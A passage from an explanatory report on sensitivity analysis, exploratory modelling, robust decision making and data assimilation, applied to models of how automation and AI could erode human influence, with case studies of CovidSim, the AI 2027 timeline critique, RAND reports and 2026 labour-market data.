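Screening ranks the inputs but doesn't say how much of the uncertainty each one causes. Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, express this as a share of the variance of the result Y. The first-order index of input i is

S_i = Var[E(Y | x_i)] / Var(Y)

To find the numerator, fix x_i at some value, average Y over all the other inputs, and see how much that average varies as x_i changes. The index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if researchers learned x_i exactly. The total index adds every interaction that involves x_i:

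S_Ti = 1 − Var[E(Y | all inputs except x_i)] / Var(Y)

The total index of an input x_i is the share of the output's variance that would remain if researchers learned every input except x_i. They can safely fix an input whose total index is near zero, but one with a first-order index near zero might still matter through interactions with other inputs.

For a simulation, the usual procedure is:

1. Draw two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, with n rows each.
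2. For each input i, copy B but take column i from A. Call this table C_i.
3. Run the model on every row of every table, which takes n(d + 2) runs.
4. Compare the results row by row.

Rows of B and C_i differ only in input i, so the differences between their results measure its total effect. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) uses a formula by Michiel Jansen:

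S_Ti ≈ (1/2n) Σ (Y_B − Y_Ci)² / Var(Y)

The first-order index is one minus the same expression with Y_A in place of Y_B, because rows of A and C_i share only input i. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) found Jansen's formula among the most accurate for total indices.

Sobol indices can require a prohibitive number of model runs. Iooss and Lemaître say that an index accurate to 10% can take 10,000 runs per input. With n = 10,000, the twelve inputs of the full three-domain model would need 140,000 runs, compared with 130 for Morris screening at r = 10. Three equations can easily be run that many times, but a simulation that took an hour per run would need 16 years, compared with five days for Morris screening. An emulator reduces the number of model runs needed, as it does in history matching. Iooss and Lemaître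 built one from 100 runs of their flood model and got Sobol indices within 15% of those from the model itself.

### The indices for the lasting loss

In the symmetric model the indices can be worked out by hand. The lasting loss is u multiplied by m, where m = 1/(1 − 2g). If u and g are independent, the variance of the product has three parts:

Var(L) = E(u)² Var(m) + E(m)² Var(u) + Var(u) Var(m)

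Suppose the push u is uniform between 0.02 and 0.08, so its mean is 0.05 and its variance is 0.0003. If the coupling g is uniform between 0 and b, then E(m) = −ln(1 − 2b)/(2b) and E(m²) = 1/(1 − 2b). For b = 0.45 these are 2.56 and 10, so the variance of m is 3.45. The coupling then contributes 0.0086 to the variance of the result, the push contributes 0.0020, and their interaction contributes 0.0010.

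| Range of g | Coupling alone | Push alone | Interaction | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 15% | 83% | 2% | 2.4 points |
| 0 to 0.3 | 36% | 60% | 4% | 3.4 points |
| 0 to 0.4 | 61% | 31% | 7% | 6.2 points |
| 0 to 0.45 | 74% | 17% | 9% | 10.8 points |

Every row uses the same equation and the same range for u. A researcher who thinks g can't exceed 0.2 should study how fast AI is displacing people, while one who allows values up to 0.45 should study the couplings. The ranking changes when the top of the range for g is about 0.35. Calling coupling "the most important parameter" therefore partly reflects how little the researcher knows about it.

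The calculation also assumes that u and g are independent, which is doubtful because both are divided by the restoring rate r and so rise together when r falls. With a push s of 0.005, a coupling k of 0.04 per year and r = 0.1, the lasting loss is 25%. A 10% rise in the push makes it 27.5%, a 10% rise in the coupling makes it 42%, and a 10% fall in the restoring rate makes it 50%. An analysis in terms of u and g would not show that the restoring rate matters most here. Varying s, k and r separately is safer, unless they are linked too. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends checking for such links before choosing a method, since standard Sobol indices require independent inputs.

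### When the range includes the critical value

Sobol indices exist only if the result has a finite variance. The average of m² is 10 when g runs up to 0.45, 50 when it runs up to 0.49, 500 at 0.499, and infinite at 0.5. A computer would still print an index at 0.5, but its value would depend on the random draws closest to 0.5, and more runs wouldn't make it converge. The formula doesn't apply above 0.5, where losses never settle.

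Capping losses at 100% makes the variance finite, but variance is a poor summary of a distribution with one cluster of modest losses and another at 100%. It is better to ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether people lose everything. If the coupling g is uniform between 0 and 0.6 and the push u has the same range as before, people lose everything in 21% of cases. Fixing u at 0.02 lowers that to 18%, and fixing it at 0.08 raises it to 23%. Sobol indices work for this question because the answer is always 0 or 1. The coupling alone explains 95% of the variance, the push alone 0.1%, and their interaction the rest.

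Density-based measures, such as one by Emanuele Borgonovo, compare the whole distribution of results before and after fixing an input, so they can be used without a variance. In the same example, fixing g at 0.3 limits losses to between 5% and 20%, while fixing u at 0.05 still allows losses from 5% to total loss, so knowing u is less informative than knowing g. Iooss and Lemaître warn that these measures can be hard to estimate.

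Regional sensitivity analysis, also called Monte Carlo filtering, groups the runs by outcome and compares the inputs across groups. Here the average g is 0.54 in the runs that end in total loss and 0.24 in the others. The average push, u, is nearly the same in both groups (5.1% and 5.0%), so the push has little to do with which runs end in total loss.

### CovidSim

Wouter Edeling, Peter Coveney and their co-authors published an analysis of this kind in 2021 for CovidSim, the code behind Imperial's Report 9. CovidSim had 940 input parameters, many of them irrelevant, such as settings for vaccines that did not yet exist. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and his co-authors chose 60 to vary in exploratory runs and kept 19 for the final analysis. They then ran the code 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios.

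Three inputs had the largest effect on predicted deaths: how much social distancing reduced contacts, how long people with symptoms waited before isolating, and how long an infected person took to become infectious. By themselves, they explained about 50% of the variance in deaths in one scenario and 67% in the other. Interactions between inputs explained at most about 20%. The first two inputs describe how people and governments behave, which is also the hardest part of a model of human influence to measure.

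CovidSim also magnified the uncertainty in its inputs. The inputs' standard deviations averaged about 20% of their means. The standard deviation for deaths was 61% of the mean in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one, about three times and twice as large. In the stricter scenario, a single run with the standard values gave 9,500 deaths, but the average over all the runs was almost twice that. Some runs gave five or six times the number in Report 9.

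Even these wide ranges did not match the actual British death toll. Within each scenario, Edeling and his co-authors kept the reproduction number and the rules for switching restrictions on and off fixed, and they could not change the model's structure. A sensitivity analysis can't measure the effects of assumptions that are held fixed, but these may have mattered more than any of the 19 inputs, since the results differed greatly between the two scenarios.

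### Auditing the assumptions

Few published analyses are as thorough as CovidSim's. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017, drawn from 19 fields, and judged that 42% did not properly explore the range of their inputs. About a third changed one input at a time, which is adequate only for linear models, and fewer than a tenth of the papers clearly used a linear model. The reviewers include prominent developers of global methods, so they may have judged strictly, but they also chose papers that other researchers copy.

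One of their explanations is that honest results can be embarrassing. A cost-benefit analysis that includes all the uncertainty may show that a project could bring large gains or large losses, which its sponsor doesn't want to hear. A modeller may then narrow the input ranges until the result looks respectable. Companies facing regulation also tend to exaggerate uncertainty because it can be useful to them, while regulators tend to play it down.

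Saltelli and colleagues recommend sensitivity auditing for models that inform policy. An auditor examines how the model's inputs affect its result and how people produced the model, including who chose the input ranges, what they left out, and whether anyone stood to gain from making the uncertainty look larger or smaller. The European Commission's guidelines on impact assessment recommend a seven-point checklist for these audits.

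An audit would be useful for any published estimate of the couplings, because the result can depend on the range chosen for a parameter. In the example, the chance of total loss is zero if g ranges from 0 to 0.45 and 21% if it ranges from 0 to 0.6. An AI company could report the first figure and a campaign for strict regulation the second, and both could have calculated correctly. Their dispute would be about the justification for the upper limit of g.

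### When the equation matters more than its parameters

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about two years. The scenario drew on a model of when AI would outperform the best human programmers. One version of the model extrapolated AI's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The horizon started at 15 minutes and took 4.5 months to double the first time. In about 40% of the simulations, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

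The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that this curve largely decides the answer in advance. The doubling times add up to

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. If each doubling took 5% less time, the wait would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30. Yet the original model treated the 10% as certain while it varied other inputs, so its published range left out one of the most influential uncertainties.

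Varying the 10% would not have captured the uncertainty about which curve to use. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to the historical data, both growing faster than exponentially. They fit almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story about which data points to trust. Their predictions for when superhuman programming would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

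In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and accepted several corrections. Fixing one bug that titotal had found moved the median date for superhuman programmers by about nine months. All the fixes together moved it from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of superhuman programmers by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

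However, they defended the shape of the curve. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. They also argued that a model with a lower starting horizon should begin with slower doublings, because the ease of the next doubling depends on what AI can already do. This answers the complaint about a billionth of a second, but it doesn't show that growth speeds up soon enough to affect the forecast, and they acknowledged great uncertainty about the curve's exact form. More broadly, they argued that people have to make plans anyway, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

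The group's revisions suggest that titotal was right about the importance of structure. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presents a rebuilt model whose median date for fully automated programming was three to five years later than the old one's. The group attributes more of its change of view to better modelling than to new evidence. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, partly because the old model had left out diminishing returns. The choice of curve still mattered, since replacing the accelerating curve with an ordinary exponential moved Kokotajlo's date from 2029 to 2034 with his other settings unchanged.

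New evidence has since moved the forecast earlier, but by less than the previous shift in the opposite direction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 after new test results and revised estimates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports slightly earlier dates again.

A modeller can include the choice of equation in a sensitivity analysis by treating it as one more input. In the earlier example, a shock removes half of people's influence when g is 0.2. Suppose half the runs use the linear model and the other half add the term 0.5x⁴. If u varies between 0.02 and 0.08, the linear runs end with losses between 3% and 13%, and all the others end in total loss. The choice of equation explains more than 99% of the variance, though this figure depends on giving each equation a probability of one half.

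## What can be decided without choosing values for the couplings?

Giving each equation a probability of one half is arbitrary, because nobody knows how likely either is to be right. Under the standard definition, which Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) apply to environmental planning, uncertainty is deep when people cannot determine the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. People disagree about all three for human influence under full automation. They may still agree on a policy if it works tolerably well whichever view is correct.

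### Many runs and no best estimate

In 1993 Steven Bankes, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, described two ways to use a model. If a system is well understood, a modeller can combine what is known into one model and use it as a substitute for the real system. For systems that are not well understood, Bankes proposed exploratory modelling, in which each run shows what would follow if a particular set of assumptions were true. The modeller makes thousands of runs and looks for patterns across them, without treating any one run as the best estimate.

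In the symmetric three-domain model, suppose the coupling k lies between 0 and 0.1 per year and the restoring rate r between 0.02 and 0.2. Losses run away when 2k exceeds r, which happens in 45% of cases if the modeller samples both ranges evenly.

The 45% describes the sample, not the probability that society will lose control, and an equally reasonable sample gives a different figure. A restoring rate of 0.02 to 0.2 per year means repair takes roughly 5 to 50 years. If the modeller samples those repair times evenly instead of the rates, losses run away in 74% of cases, even with the same model and limits.

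### Finding the dangerous region

The location of the runaway cases is more informative than their number. Scenario discovery looks for a simple description of the inputs that lead to a given outcome. It often uses the patient rule induction method (PRIM), an algorithm that Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999:

1. Start with a box that contains every case.
2. Try cutting a thin slice, such as 5% of the cases, from each side of the box in turn.
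3. Make the cut that leaves the highest share of runaway cases inside.
4. Repeat until the box becomes too small to be useful.
5. Look back over the sequence of boxes and choose one.

In the example, the first cut removes the weakest couplings and raises the share of runaway cases from 45% to 47.4%. The cuts are small so that one unlucky choice has little effect on the result.

Analysts judge a box by its density and coverage. Density is the share of cases inside the box that run away, and coverage is the share of all runaway cases that the box contains. A smaller box usually has higher density but lower coverage.

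| Box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 45% | 100% |
| k above 0.03 and r below 0.14 | 81% | 84% |
| k above 0.04 and r below 0.12 | 93% | 69% |
| k above 0.05 and r below 0.10 | 100% | 49% |

The last box gives a policymaker a rule that is easy to remember and has no exceptions in this model, but it covers only half of the dangerous cases. No box without exceptions can cover more, because the true boundary runs diagonally across the sample and the sides of a box are parallel to the axes. PRIM can only find simple rules in terms of the inputs it receives. If the modeller had used the ratio k/r as an input, the single condition "k/r above 0.5" would have had a density and a coverage of 100%.

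### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes built these experiments into a procedure for choosing policies, which they set out at RAND in 2003. Robust decision making has five steps:

1. With the people who will make the decision or live with it, list the uncertainties, the available policies, the measures of success and the relationships that connect them.
2. Run every policy in every sampled future.
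3. Score each policy across all the futures.
4. Use scenario discovery to describe the futures in which the most promising policy fails.
5. Change the policy to deal with those futures, and test it again.

The first step is slow because someone has to turn people's descriptions of a problem into equations. Pei and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant draft models of lake pollution and an electricity market, and got acceptable results after a few rounds of human correction. The lake problem is a standard exercise with public code, so it was an easier test than modeling human influence would be.

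In the third step, analysts can score a policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. They can also use satisficing, which counts the futures in which the policy meets a minimum standard.

Take the two societies with identical records, one with strong couplings and fast repair and the other with weak couplings and slow repair, both heading for a lasting loss of 50%. Suppose a government that doesn't know which of them it governs can afford one of three policies:

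| Policy | Lasting loss, fast-repair society | Lasting loss, slow-repair society | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every coupling | 9% | 33% | 17 points |
| Raise the restoring rate by 0.02 per year | 17% | 17% | 8 points |
| Halve the direct push | 25% | 25% | 16 points |

Raising the restoring rate has the smallest maximum regret and is the only policy that keeps losses below 20% in both societies, so the government can choose it without knowing the coupling. But if the government requires losses below 10%, only halving the couplings succeeds, and only in the fast-repair society.

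Across the full sample of k and r, halving the couplings works best instead, because many of the sampled couplings are stronger than in either society. Losses run away in 18% of cases if the government halves the couplings, 36% if it raises the restoring rate and 45% if it halves the push.

Scenario discovery then shows that half of the cases where halving the couplings still fails have an original coupling above 0.06 and a restoring rate below 0.06. Slow repair contributes to these failures, so the natural revision is to raise the restoring rate as well. With both policies, losses run away in 10% of cases.

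### Which kind of automation to reward

*Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, applied robust decision making to a related economic question. Its model separates horizontal automation, in which machines take over tasks from people, from vertical automation, which improves processes machines already run. A government can encourage or discourage each kind.

Sytsma tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives in thousands of simulated futures that differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how strongly tasks in production complement one another. The results included yearly growth in income and inequality, each package's regret, and how often the package reached a chosen goal.

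Whatever the goal, all the best packages strongly rewarded vertical automation (improvements to existing automation). They differed more on horizontal automation (the spread of automation to new tasks), which some encouraged and others moderately restrained. Which approach did better depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without incentives. Many packages could deliver moderate growth, but fewer could deliver growth fast enough to reshape the world economy, and those needed increasingly specific technological conditions.

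Sytsma suggests that a government that wants to keep growth at its historical rate and limit inequality should combine strong rewards for vertical automation with moderate restraint on horizontal automation. The restraint could come from existing institutions, such as unions, professional standards and taxes. Governments would also need better statistics, since current measures do not clearly separate the two kinds of automation within firms.

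The report describes robustness as the "probability" of reaching a goal across scenarios. Calling either this or the 45% a probability is misleading because both figures depend on how Sytsma sampled the futures. The finding about vertical automation depends less on the sampling, since it held for every goal. But it applies only to the transition, because full automation would leave little horizontal automation to restrain.

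### A race between two economies

A second RAND report resembles the three-domain model more closely. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when one economy's early lead in AI would fade and when it would keep growing. In the simplest version, x is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z is its advantage in how widely it uses AI. Once any temporary head start is over,

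dx/dt = λ_x x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

where β is how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how much better technology widens its use. A negative λ means that a gap closes by itself, as rivals copy the leader. If both are negative, the lead grows only when βρ exceeds λ_x λ_z. This is the same condition as a loop gain above 1, with β and ρ as the couplings and the two λs as the restoring rates. The full model adds gaps in computing hardware and capital, so that a richer economy can also buy more hardware.

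Nobody has measured β or ρ for human-level AI, so Sytsma let both vary from 0 to 1. The model was stable in about a fifth of 4,000 runs, which means the lead would fade. In about half, the leader's income became 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Of those runs, 96% had a positive λ_x, which means better AI directly speeds up further improvement. Most of the rest came from a slower loop in which income pays for hardware, hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves the technology.

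Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest response restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed its infrastructure construction. It prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI but in only 12% of the runs with it. The 93% is based on just over 80 runs.

According to Sytsma, acting early may matter more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with self-improving AI, where the strongest response succeeded about 25% of the time if it came early. It fits the other runs less well, because strengthening the response from weak to strong in those runs raised its success rate from 30% to 93% with no change in timing.

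### What the models leave out

Neither report models the couplings that the argument for gradual disempowerment depends on. In these models, firms cannot use their profits to change laws, and AI-made culture does not change what voters want. The second report also leaves out institutional responses and alliances. It compares economies with each other rather than people with machines, so a country could win Sytsma's race while its citizens lost their influence over it.

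A third RAND report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), puts a rough value on such omissions. It compares a future of autonomous AI agents with one in which AI remains a tool. Giving up the agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought benefits outside the model, such as safety, stability or a fairer distribution of income, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP. Human influence could be one of those benefits, but a growth model can't be used to estimate its value.

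Researchers could add the missing links to an exploratory model without knowing how strong they are, since they would test a range of strengths anyway. Policy institutes might share one open model, adapt it to their own questions and search it for futures in which their plans fail. This would save work, but the institutes would make more similar mistakes. If the shared model left out a way that companies gain political power, every institute's plan could fail in the same way.

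### Plans with signposts

A government can adopt an adaptive plan instead of choosing one policy for every future. Such a plan has a first set of measures, signposts to monitor, a trigger value for each signpost, and a response prepared in advance. Some measures belong in the first set because they are useful in nearly every future. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, call these "no-regret steps" and identify several after comparing six possible American strategies.

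Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes a similar approach without a simulation. It identifies where rival camps disagree about AI and work, such as how quickly firms will adopt AI and how many new jobs will appear, and uses those disagreements to choose indicators for policymakers to follow. Anthropic has grouped policy ideas by the speed of change. Its milder proposals include retraining and easier permits for infrastructure. If wages fall and many people lose their jobs, it suggests more support for displaced workers and perhaps taxes on automation, and it offers more ambitious measures for faster scenarios. To turn such a list into an adaptive plan, a government would have to decide in advance which figures would trigger a move from one group of policies to the next.

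The trigger has to leave enough time to act. In the version of the three-domain model with a bent coupling, suppose AI's direct push has risen to 0.007 per year and the prepared response would return it to 0.005. The response works only if the loss is still below about 19% when it takes effect. With a trigger at 15%, the government has about 30 years to carry out the response, or about three years if the push has risen to 0.02 instead. A trigger at 20% is too late in both cases.

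*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reports a similar effect for wealth. In its simulations, deeper automation makes wealth more concentrated and makes the concentration happen faster, which shortens the period in which intervention is easy. The result depends on an assumed link between concentration and capital's share of income, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how much time a real government would have. An early, sensitive signpost gives more time to act but produces more false alarms, and carrying out a prepared response to one can be expensive.

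### Is this just a way of hiding the assumptions?

As in sensitivity analysis, the choice of range can largely decide the result. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, λ_x ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in 62.5% of draws. Any positive value makes the lead grow, whatever the other parameters are. Sytsma based the upper limit on estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, then assumed for simplicity that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up and the rest would spread to rivals. If the leader kept only 5%, the limit would be about 0.1, and λ_x would be positive in 25% of draws.

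Defenders of exploratory modelling can answer that its most useful results are boundaries, not percentages. If the modeller raises the upper limit of r in the first example from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of runaway cases falls from 45% to 21%, but losses still run away exactly when 2k exceeds r. This argument supports scenario discovery better than it supports policy rankings, since the best of the three policies changed when the full sample replaced the two societies. A ranking is trustworthy only if it stays the same across several reasonable samples.

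Robust policies can also be too cautious. A policy's largest regret comes from a single future, so adding one extreme future to the sample can change which policy is chosen. But regret also includes benefits lost to caution. A ban on automation might prevent every runaway loss and still have a large regret in futures where the couplings are weak, because people would have given up cheap goods and medical advances for nothing. This holds only if the model measures those benefits as well as influence. Satisficing is less sensitive to one extreme future, and an adaptive plan can postpone the most burdensome precautions until a signpost justifies them.

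A Bayesian would object that refusing to use probabilities throws away information. Experts may have good reasons to think a restoring rate of 0.02 is less likely than one of 0.1, and sampling evenly ignores those reasons. Any choice of policy also implies some view of the probabilities.

Robust decision making can introduce probabilities at the end, by calculating how likely someone would have to think a scenario is to prefer one policy to another. In the example of the two societies, halving the couplings gives a lower expected loss than raising the restoring rate only if the chance of living in the fast-repair society is above 69%. Two advisers who put that chance at 10% and 60% disagree about the couplings, but both should recommend raising the restoring rate. If they put it at 60% and 80%, their disagreement affects the decision, and it is worth gathering evidence to settle it.

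## How should estimates be revised as evidence about AI's effects arrives?

Evidence that could settle disputes over the couplings will arrive gradually, in each year's tax receipts, surveys and payroll records. Data assimilation is a family of methods for feeding such data into a model while it runs, as weather forecasters do every day. Calibrating the model only once is unlikely to be enough because, according to *Data assimilation and agent-based modelling*, even a perfectly calibrated model of a complex system diverges from reality as the system changes.

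### Forecast, compare, correct

The Kalman filter is the standard method. It forecasts the next reading, compares the forecast with the actual reading, and closes part of the gap. For a single quantity the rule is

K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast)

new variance = (1 − K) × P

where P is the variance of the forecast and R is the variance of the error in the reading. Suppose a model forecasts that people have lost 6% of their political influence, give or take 1 percentage point, and a survey puts the loss at 9%, give or take 2 points. Then K is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The estimate moves to 6.6%, and its margin shrinks to 0.9 points.

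The same gap can also correct a parameter that nobody observes, provided that it affects the forecast. The correction to the relative coupling g is

(covariance of g with the forecast loss) / (P + R) × (reading − forecast)

If the modeller initially estimated g at 0.4, give or take 0.1, and g has a correlation of 0.5 with the forecast loss, the covariance is 0.05. The correction is 0.05/5 × 3 = 0.03, which raises g to 0.43.

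For a large simulation, nobody can write down P or the covariance. The ensemble Kalman filter estimates them from many copies of the model, as Ward, Evans and Malleson (2016), in *Dynamic calibration of agent-based models using data assimilation*, explain:

1. Start perhaps 100 copies, each with slightly different conditions and parameter values.
2. Run them all forward to the date of the next reading.
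3. Calculate the variances and covariances from the spread of the copies.
4. Correct each copy with the Kalman rule, adding a different random error to the reading each time so that the copies keep a realistic spread.
5. Repeat when the next reading arrives.

A particle filter also runs many copies, but it weights each one by how well it predicted the reading. It then drops copies with little weight and duplicates the best ones. Unlike the Kalman filter, it doesn't assume that uncertainty follows a bell curve, which would be wrong for the model with a bent coupling. If half the copies settle at a loss of 7% and half at 88%, a bell curve would centre on about 48%, a level where no society in the model can stay. However, a particle filter takes more computing time, since it may need thousands of copies where an ensemble filter needs hundreds.

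### When the parameter moves

The uncertainty a filter assigns to its estimates shrinks with each reading, so new readings change those estimates less and less. If a parameter then changes, the estimates may not respond to the evidence, a failure called filter divergence. This is a serious risk for couplings, which would probably change as automation spreads.

Wunrow, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers*, tested ways to keep a filter responsive to change on 47,871 simulated epidemics in which the virus abruptly became more contagious. By the end of the second wave, an ordinary ensemble filter, which runs many copies of a model, had a typical error of 1.17 in the reproduction number. Widening the spread of the copies by a fixed factor after each reading cut the error to 0.53, and adjusting the widening to how badly the forecasts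 were missing cut it to 0.39. But widening the spread also makes estimates less precise while nothing is changing. Early in the second wave, the adaptive version had an error of 0.36, against 0.27 for the ordinary filter.

The same trade-off would apply to g. A modeller who lets g take a random step of about 0.02 each year allows it to drift by about 0.09 over 20 years. That is nearly the gap between a g of 0.45, at which losses eventually settle, and a g of 0.55, at which they don't.

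### Flu seasons and shoppers

Jeffrey Shaman, Alicia Karspeck and their colleagues applied these methods to seasonal influenza. Their system corrects a model much like the SIR model every week, using estimates of flu activity based partly on internet searches. *Forecasting influenza outbreak dynamics in Melbourne from Internet search query surveillance data* reports that they could predict the date of the peak four to six weeks ahead in 108 American cities. In the 2012–13 season, however, the system often estimated that the peak had passed while the readings were still rising. Shaman's team attributed this partly to intense media coverage. A survey on feelings of powerlessness could have the same fault, because news about AI might change people's answers before AI had changed anything else.

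*Comparison of Filtering Methods for the Modeling and Retrospective Forecasting of Influenza* (Yang, Karspeck and Shaman, 2014) compared six filters on seven flu seasons in 115 cities. The filters predicted the peak week with similar accuracy, though particle filters did slightly better for peaks one to five weeks ahead and ensemble filters did better at recognising peaks that had already passed.

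Ward and colleagues applied the ensemble filter to social behaviour. In a test with simulated data, people entered an area at one fixed rate and left at another. After 100 readings the filter gave narrow ranges for both rates, but the true values lay outside them. It had estimated only their ratio well, which determines how many people are usually there (200.3, against a true value of 203.5). A filter fed with the shared path of losses would likewise estimate the net repair, r(1 − 2g), but could give a narrow range for g that excludes the true value.

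They then simulated shoppers and workers on a busy street in Leeds and corrected the model each hour with counts from a camera. The table compares the model's forecasts over 30 weekdays with much simpler ones.

| Forecast | Typical error (people per hour) |
|---|---|
| Same hour a week earlier | 330 |
| Same hour the day before | 436 |
| Simulation with 1,000 copies | 457 |
| The previous hour | 519 |
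| Simulation with 100 copies | 549 |
| Average for that hour | 565 |

A forecast that repeated last week's count beat the simulation by a wide margin. Ward and colleagues point out that the simple forecasts use past data that their model doesn't, and the simulation can at least be used to explore what would happen if behaviour changed. Even so, a model of human influence should predict better than "the same as last year" before anyone trusts its estimates of how strongly one kind of influence affects another.

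### How long before the paths separate?

Even a perfect filter can't distinguish two values of g until they produce different data. In the symmetric three-domain model with the usual push and restoring rate, the losses at g = 0.45 and g = 0.55 differ by only half a percentage point after ten years. After 20 years they are 9.1% and 11.1%.

Suppose researchers take one reading a year with an error of 2 percentage points, and know everything except which of the two values is right. To find the separation in standard errors, they divide each year's difference by the error, square the results, add them up and take the square root. The separation reaches two standard errors after about 20 years. A typical record then favours the true value by about 7 to 1, so someone who began with even odds would be about 88% sure.

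| Change to the readings | Years until two standard errors |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Error of 1 point instead of 2 | 15 |
| Direct push twice as strong | 15 |
| Ten regions with independent errors | 13 |
| Ten regions whose errors have a correlation of 0.65 | 19 |
| Direct push unknown | about 35 |

Halving the measurement error saves only five of the 20 years. The difference between the paths grows roughly with the square of time, so most of the information comes from the last few years. Data from more regions help if the regions are independent, but the fifth row uses the correlation Schötz found between the economies of regions in the same country. Places that automate early are more useful, because a stronger push makes the paths diverge faster. The last row is probably the most realistic, since researchers would have to estimate the direct push from the same record.

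### What the economic indicators show in 2026

Researchers could shorten the wait by measuring the direct push separately. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World*, propose two indicators of how far AI has spread: the share of income that goes to AI capital, and the price of renting that capital. In their basic model,

ln(AI's income / labour's income) = constant + (σ − 1) × ln(wage / rental price of AI)

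where σ is the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour. They estimate that the price of AI services, adjusted for capability, fell by 38.5% a year between March 2023 and March 2026. With steady wages, AI's income relative to labour's would then rise by about 28% a year if σ is 1.5 and fall by about 5% if it is 0.9. Watching both indicators therefore gives evidence about σ.

The price estimate is rough. It uses 19 model releases, and its 95% interval runs from a 14% annual fall to a 56% annual fall. Bontadini and colleagues also divide each price by a benchmark score on a scale with no natural zero, so the estimated rate depends on the scale they chose.

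Cloud services also distort the income share. Suppose a law firm pays $10 million in wages and $2 million for AI it uses over the internet. Economically, the $2 million is rent for capital, so AI's income is 20% of labour's. National accounts treat it as an ordinary purchase, like stationery, so the firm appears to use no AI capital, and the $2 million appears as profit at the AI company. The measured share is therefore too low in industries that use AI and too high in those that produce it, though the national total may hardly change. The 2025 revision of the international accounting rules fixes this for some long-term leases but not for pay-per-use AI, which is the most common kind.

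*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses American payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, finds no widespread loss of jobs up to June 2026. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap, which was 15% a year earlier, comes mainly from reduced hiring and appears where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

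Studies of individual firms are more positive. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) finds that French firms' employment and sales rose after they adopted AI, although employment fell with some uses, such as administration. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* finds a 4% gain in labour productivity and no harm to employment within firms, based on more than 12,000 European and American firms. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* reports a study of 21,559 American firms in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their staff by 10.2% over two years. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* notes that many of these were start-ups or venture-backed companies under pressure to grow.

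Both sets of findings could be right. A firm that adopts AI may win customers from competitors, which then employ fewer people, and a study of adopters would include only the gain. Growing firms can also hire experienced staff instead of graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is weaker in national surveys. A modeller should treat the 19% as an estimate, with a wide margin of error, of AI's direct effect on one group of workers.

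Data on the use of AI are patchy. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites US Census Bureau figures showing that fewer than 10% of businesses in most sectors use AI, whereas surveys cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues put use among workers near 50%. Tawil's Carnegie Endowment paper *The AI Labor Debate* (2026) notes that businesses answer the Census survey with only a yes or no, so it doesn't measure how much they use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index is more detailed. It matches conversations with Claude to work tasks and classes each use as automating or assisting, but it covers only customers of Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

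Both publications list what to watch next. Tawil recommends tracking how reliably AI does real work, how much the first adopters spend on it, and whether it replaces or assists people. AI Frontiers chooses signals that would separate rival forecasts:

- Pay gaps between occupations would narrow if AI were mastering the difficult tasks in nursing and teaching as well as the easy ones in copywriting.
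- Adoption would speed up in healthcare if regulation were not holding it back.
- Research output would grow with computing power rather than with the number of researchers if AI were automating discovery.

### The missing political and cultural series

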